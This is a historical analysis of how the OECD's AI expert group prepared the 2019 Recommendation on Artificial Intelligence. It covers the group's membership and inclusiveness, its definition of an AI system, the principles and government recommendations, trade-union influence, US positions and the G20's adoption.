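AIGO held its last meeting in Dubai on 8 and 9 February, just before the annual World Government Summit. The Emirati ministry for AI, which Hodes advised, hosted it. World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* gives the dates as 7 to 9 February, but the 7th is only the day of arrival in the itinerary attached to Juárez Mojica's report. The group was scheduled to meet at a hotel for seven hours on the Friday and four on the Saturday morning.

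The members worked on the latest version of "Scoping Principles to Foster Trust in and Adoption of AI". Juárez Mojica wrote that they exhaustively reviewed its text and structure and then approved it "en lo general". In Mexican legislative practice, this means approving a text as a whole while leaving individual provisions open to amendment. He may have used the phrase more loosely, but he did not write that the members agreed on every point. The "What is AI" subgroup presented its definition of AI, with diagrams, for an annex.

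The Japanese briefing, written less than three weeks later, describes the result as having two parts, one on principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI and one on national policies and international cooperation. So at some point after October, the group or the Secretariat dropped the separate operational section from the three-part outline. The sources do not show who wanted this or why.

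### How inclusive the process was

The background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the process as "inclusive and participatory" and refers to over 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia. The membership list supports this as far as sectors go, with at least one member from each.

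The balance between the sectors is less impressive. Industry had about nine members, counting those from BIAC and the invited experts from companies and AI laboratories, although OpenAI was still a non-profit at the time. Civil society had four, counting Miailhe and Dixon, and the unions had two. Fifteen of the 55 members were women, going by the titles in the list.

The group was narrower geographically. Sixteen of the OECD's 36 member countries at the time had no delegate on the list, including Italy, the only G7 country missing. Those countries would be able to give their views later, in CDEP. China and India had no one in AIGO and, because they were not OECD members, would have no say in CDEP either. No government from Africa or South America had anyone in AIGO. China's absence mattered most for a standard on AI, since Perset and Nishigata's slides listed it directly after the United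 States among the main destinations for private investment in AI start-ups. It is unclear whether the OECD invited China, but it was clearly willing to include some non-member governments, not all of them democracies.

American institutions were well represented. At least 14 members worked for the US government or for American companies, universities and other organisations, not counting DeepMind and the IEEE. Some of this representation was reasonable, because much of the leading research took place in the United States.

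The cost of attending may also have affected who could contribute. Under the later network's rules, the OECD does not pay experts for their work or travel. If this was also true in 2018, a ministry or a technology company could attend four meetings on three continents much more easily than a small campaign group could. The membership list does not record who attended each meeting.

The European Commission's expert group worked more openly. The Commission appointed its 52 members in June 2018, and they published a draft of their ethics guidelines on 18 December, months before the final version was due. AIGO showed its draft to a conference audience at MIT, but the OECD published a paper on the group's deliberations only in November 2019, half a year after the Council had adopted the Recommendation. People outside AIGO and its nominating bodies therefore had little chance to comment while the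 experts were still writing. Keeping the draft confidential may have made it easier for governments to compromise, but the process was more "participatory" for the 55 members than for the public.

Participants praised the group's work and often their own part in it. USCIB wrote that the four companies' experts had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. Juárez Mojica told his colleagues that his trip to Dubai had put Mexico's views at the centre of the discussions. Chakchouk (2018), speaking in Japan in December, called AIGO a very important working group, although UNESCO was by then studying a global ethical standard of its own. None of these accounts mentions a dispute within the group, but there were almost certainly some, since it brought together 55 people from governments, companies and unions to discuss a subject on which speakers had disagreed in 2016 and 2017.

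Rotenberg's approval carries more weight because his organisation often criticised both governments and technology companies. The OECD (2020) quotes him as saying in February 2020 that it was "the right place to do this work" because of its commitment to both economic growth and democratic values. He was speaking at a two-day event that included the first meeting of the successor network and the launch of the AI observatory. At least 13 of AIGO's 55 members took part, and one of them, Murray, chaired the new network.

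## From the experts' proposal to the Recommendation of May 2019

AIGO finished its work in Dubai in February 2019 and gave CDEP a description of AI systems and a proposed set of principles. CDEP's governments approved a draft Recommendation five weeks later, and the Council adopted it in May. The adopted text stays close to what is known of the experts' proposal, but it leaves much to the judgement of those who apply it.

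### AIGO's model of an AI system

According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, the organisation chose from the outset to define an "AI system" rather than AI itself because a system is "more tangible and actionable" for policymakers. A government can test a system or order a company to withdraw it, but it can hardly do either with a field of research.

AIGO based its model of an AI system on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *The technical landscape*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, describes the model's three elements. Sensors collect raw data from an environment, "operational logic" turns the data into an output that serves given objectives, and actuators use the output to change the environment.

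AIGO then divided the operational logic into building a model, the model itself and using the model to reach a result. A model represents part of the world outside the system. People can write it from expert knowledge, or an algorithm can learn it from data, so the description covers hand-written rules as well as neural networks. Sensors and actuators can be machines or humans, so a system that only advises a person also counts.

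The Recommendation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives", with varying levels of autonomy, by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. The book's version has an extra sentence, which describes the system as perceiving its environment, abstracting what it perceives into models and using the models to work out options. Without that sentence, the legal definition is shorter and less tied to one technical account, but less helpful for telling an AI system from ordinary software. The OECD later conceded that there is no clear line between the two.

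The definition spread widely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of official definitions, traces most of those in regulation and technical standards to a few sources, mainly Russell and Norvig's textbook and AIGO's paper. The two are hardly independent, since AIGO relied on the textbook.

The weakest part of the 2019 wording was "human-defined objectives". The phrase fits a large language model less well than a program that a developer has designed to win at chess, because the language model learns to imitate human writing and its engineers may not know what objectives are implicit in the data. In November 2023 the governments replaced the phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that the definition covered generative AI.

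The problem was not entirely new in 2023. Speakers at the OECD's 2017 conference had presented systems that would infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and the objectives of such systems are not fully known in advance. AIGO wanted a description that would hold in both the short and long term, and this part of it lasted four and a half years.

### A credit-scoring system, step by step

One of the OECD's examples is a system that scores loan applicants. Its objective is to judge creditworthiness. It uses machine-based inputs, such as records of past borrowers and whether they repaid, and human-based inputs, which are a set of rules. From these it builds a statistical model, which it uses to score each new applicant. The score is a recommendation to grant or refuse the loan. The environment it influences is whether people get loans. In AIGO's terms, a bank employee who acts on the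 score is an actuator.

AIGO also described four phases in the life of a system. For a bank that builds its own scoring system, they would look like this:

1. Design, data and modelling: the bank sets out the system's purpose and assumptions, collects and cleans the repayment records, documents how it obtained them, and trains the model.
2. Verification and validation: the bank tests how well the model performs, for instance whether it misjudges some groups of applicants more often than others.
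3. Deployment: the bank runs a pilot, checks that the system works with its older software and complies with the law, and prepares its staff.
4. Operation and monitoring: the bank keeps assessing the scores and their effects, and goes back to an earlier phase or retires the system if something is wrong.

The phases often repeat and need not follow this order. The OECD did not intend them as a new technical standard. In the Recommendation, they serve mainly to settle who has responsibilities. "AI actors" are all those who play an active part in the lifecycle, including organisations that only deploy or operate a system. If a bank buys its scoring system from a software company, both are therefore AI actors. Japan's proposal of 2016 covered only research and development, so it would have applied to the software company but not the bank. People who apply to the bank for loans are "stakeholders",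 a wider category that includes everyone a system affects.

### From three parts to two

The separate operational section in the autumn outline was gone by the end of February 2019, leaving one part for everyone involved with AI and one for governments.

The OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019), another chapter of the same book, lists five priorities that build on AIGO's work: inclusive and sustainable growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The Recommendation covers the same five subjects in the same order. This suggests, but does not prove, that CDEP kept the experts' framework. The chapter lists the finished Recommendation among its references, so OECD staff may have matched the chapter to it.

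Much of the operational material went into the fourth principle, on robustness, security and safety. Under this principle, AI actors should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind an outcome, and should manage risks in every phase of the lifecycle. These duties fit there a little awkwardly, since a bank, for example, needs to trace a decision mainly so that it can answer for it. When the governments revised the text in 2024, they moved both duties to the accountability principle, which the OECD called the most appropriate place for them.

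The part on policy frameworks became five recommendations to governments:

1. Invest in AI research and development, including open datasets that are representative and respect privacy.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, for example through data trusts, which are arrangements for sharing data safely and fairly.
3. Shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy systems move from research into use, including controlled settings in which to test them.
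4. Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market.
5. Cooperate internationally.

These are mostly measures to promote AI. Only the third deals directly with regulation, and under it governments should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

### Approval in March and adoption in May

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 25 February, Gurría (2019) called the experts' agreement in Dubai "an immense achievement". He said he hoped for intergovernmental guidelines by the middle of the year.

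CDEP drafted the Recommendation from AIGO's final document and consulted other OECD bodies, which the OECD's background note does not name. The committee approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, at about 4 p.m. on the Friday according to *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (Dixon, 2019). Dixon, one of AIGO's invited experts, also attended CDEP's meetings as a delegate, at Carblanc's invitation and with help from CSISAC. At least one civil society expert could therefore follow the text from the expert group into the committee.

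The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May, at its annual meeting of ministers. All 36 OECD members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*, a statement from the same day, names the other four non-members but not Peru or Romania, which may have joined at the last moment.

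Having the text ready in March helped. According to TUAC (2019), the ministers failed for the third year in a row to agree on a full joint statement. They agreed only on a short declaration that listed reports and instruments prepared before the meeting, including the AI Recommendation.

### What survived from 2016

The table compares Japan's eight principles with AIGO's priorities, as the OECD summarised them, and with the adopted text.

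| Subject | Japan, 2016 | AIGO, February 2019 | Recommendation, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and well-being | None | Inclusive and sustainable growth, well-being | The same, with less inequality and protection of nature |
| Values and rights | Ethics; privacy | Human-centred values and fairness | Rule of law, human rights, democratic values, privacy, fairness, labour rights |
| Transparency | People can explain and verify behaviour | Transparent use and operation | Also information with which people can challenge an outcome |
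| Human control | Controllability; user assistance | No separate priority | "Capacity for human determination", as one example of a safeguard |
| Safety | Security; safety | Robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety, with traceability and risk management |
| Accountability | Researchers and developers | For predictions and the decisions that follow | All AI actors, for proper functioning and respect for the principles |
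| Government policy | None | A separate part | Five recommendations |

Six of Japan's eight principles have clear counterparts in the Recommendation: transparency, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Other lists from 2016 contained some of the same ideas, so the overlap does not show that the OECD took them from Japan. Of the remaining two principles, user assistance has no direct counterpart, and controllability appears in the Recommendation only as an example.

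The main additions were fairness, growth and human rights. The reference to human rights matters because, as the OECD chapter explains, human rights law is directed at states, while companies do much of the work on AI. In the Recommendation, governments asked companies to respect these rights too, but the request was not legally binding.

### What the governments left open

Four of the five principles contain a qualification. Safeguards, information for users and traceability should all be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. Accountability depends on an actor's role and the context. The first principle, on growth and well-being, is unqualified, but it is so general that a qualification would add little.

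There is a good case for these phrases. A news recommendation usually does less damage than a wrong prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, so the two systems do not need the same safeguards. Some models are also almost impossible to explain, as Webb of Google had warned in 2016, and a duty to explain every result would rule them out. The reference to the state of the art means expectations should rise as methods improve.

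The Recommendation does not specify who decides what is appropriate. In practice it will often be the company that runs the system. A bank could argue that a short list of standard reasons is enough for a rejected applicant, and nothing in the Recommendation would settle the matter. The OECD's summary of AIGO's priorities has no such qualifications, but it gives each priority only one line and would omit them anyway, so it does not show whether the experts or the governments introduced them.

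The text is firmer on the right to challenge a decision. People harmed by a system should be able to contest the outcome on the basis of "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. Speakers at the 2016 forum had asked for something very similar. The 2024 revision weakened this part by requiring AI actors to provide such information only "where feasible and useful".

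The Recommendation does not ban any use of AI. Autonomous weapons, which some participants in 2016 had wanted to ban, do not appear in the principles. A ban would have needed agreement from every member, and the experts' forums had never come close to agreeing on one. The principles also contain no rules on who pays when a system causes harm, and no duty to ensure that people can override or shut down a dangerous system. The governments added a provision on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems in 2024.

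Some civil society groups wanted more than the OECD principles. Nine days after the adoption, Rotenberg's organisation, EPIC (2019), urged the United States to implement the principles but also to "go further" and adopt the Universal Guidelines for AI, which over 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed.

### The trade unions' demands

The unions offer the best test of outside influence, because TUAC published a list of nine priorities after AIGO's first meeting in September 2018. Several have a recognisable counterpart in the final text:

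- TUAC wanted strategies, with funding, to help workers keep or change their jobs. Governments should now ensure a "fair transition" through training, support for displaced workers and access to new opportunities, but the text has no commitment on funding.
- TUAC wanted collective bargaining over AI. The Recommendation has "social dialogue", a broader and weaker term for talks between unions, employers and governments, and a reference to internationally recognised labour rights.
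- TUAC wanted humans "in command" and a right of explanation. It got the capacity for human determination and the provisions on understanding and challenging outcomes, all with the qualification about context.
- TUAC wanted lifelong training, with unions helping to run it. The training is there, but the unions' role in running it is not.
- TUAC wanted audits for bias and security risks, and a discussion of liability. AI actors should manage the risk of bias, but the principles do not require audits or deal with liability.

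The Recommendation also has counterparts to TUAC's calls for public research and good-quality data, though unions were not alone in making these demands. It has no counterpart to TUAC's demand that AI must never be "humanised".

The labour recommendation is worded more directly than most of the others. Governments "should consider" investing in research and should review their regulation "as appropriate", but they simply "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition. In TUAC (2017), the unions had asked for a "just transition", a term they had developed for climate policy and that the Paris climate agreement had taken up. It is unclear why "just" became "fair", though some governments may have wanted to avoid the commitments attached to the older term.

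It is hard to establish how much of this was due to TUAC. Perset and Nishigata had already listed skills policies and "social protection and dialogue" among the tasks of government in their slides of October 2018, and the Recommendation's preamble cites a 2016 statement by OECD labour ministers. But the unions had proposed their ideas before those slides, and two of their people sat in AIGO. The unions probably strengthened a section that would have existed without them.

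TUAC welcomed the result but wanted more attention to algorithms that affect pay on online platforms, to workers' data, and to bias in recruitment and personnel decisions. It also called for stronger bargaining rights and for union seats at the AI observatory. Business asked for less, and USCIB (2019) praised the principles for not being prescriptive.

### Who had the last word

The OECD describes the process as participatory, with input from a broad range of sources throughout. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states kept decisive influence at every step. He writes that outside experts typically take part early and informally, while governments set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and control how they are carried out. In his view, AIGO fits this pattern because it drafted only an "input document" that intergovernmental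 bodies then developed and adopted.

The two descriptions are compatible, since one is mainly about who contributed and the other about who decided. Natorski is clearly right about who decided, because no expert had a vote in CDEP or the Council, and most of AIGO's own members came from governments. But "input document" understates what the experts did. The OECD (2020) later wrote that their proposal "formed the basis" for the principles, and the committee kept the core of the definition and probably the five headings unchanged. The delegates also had little time to start again, with five weeks between Dubai and the approval in March.

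Natorski adds that the chair, Min, steered the debates towards a framework that the United States would accept. His source is one anonymous interview with a government representative in June 2025, six years after the event. This is thin evidence for what Min intended, but the claim is plausible because the OECD works by consensus, so a chair needs every member's support, and American support was uncertain in 2019. The White House had just declined to back the Christchurch Call, an international pledge against online extremism (Fortune, 2019).

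In Paris that week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, said that the United States had helped to draft the principles, according to a copy of his speech at the database LittleSis. He wanted more research into difficult issues "before suggesting regulatory action". VentureBeat's *OECD releases AI recommendations for 36 nation states* reported that he also warned against regulation that stifles innovation. Non-binding principles with a strong emphasis on research suited the American position well.

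The United States also wanted the text to reinforce democratic values. Wyckoff told the National Observer (2019) that the country was keen on a path "more in line with the OECD and our values". The values were easier to agree on than rules would have been. Fortune's writer found the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" but still thought it better for the United States to join than to stay out. Kratsios called the adoption "a historic step". Jessica Cussins Newman's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, in The Hill, quoted him and argued that American support and openness to non-members gave the OECD text a better chance of spreading than the European Commission's ethics guidelines.

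### The G20 in June

In June 2019 ministers of the G20, a group of major economies that Japan chaired that year, agreed on AI principles derived from the OECD's. The G20's leaders welcomed the principles at their summit in Osaka at the end of the month. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines, notes that the G20 principles, like the OECD's, were non-binding, and that China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD.

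China thus accepted principles that it had played no formal part in writing. China and Russia both supported the G20's version, but this did not make them Adherents to the Recommendation.
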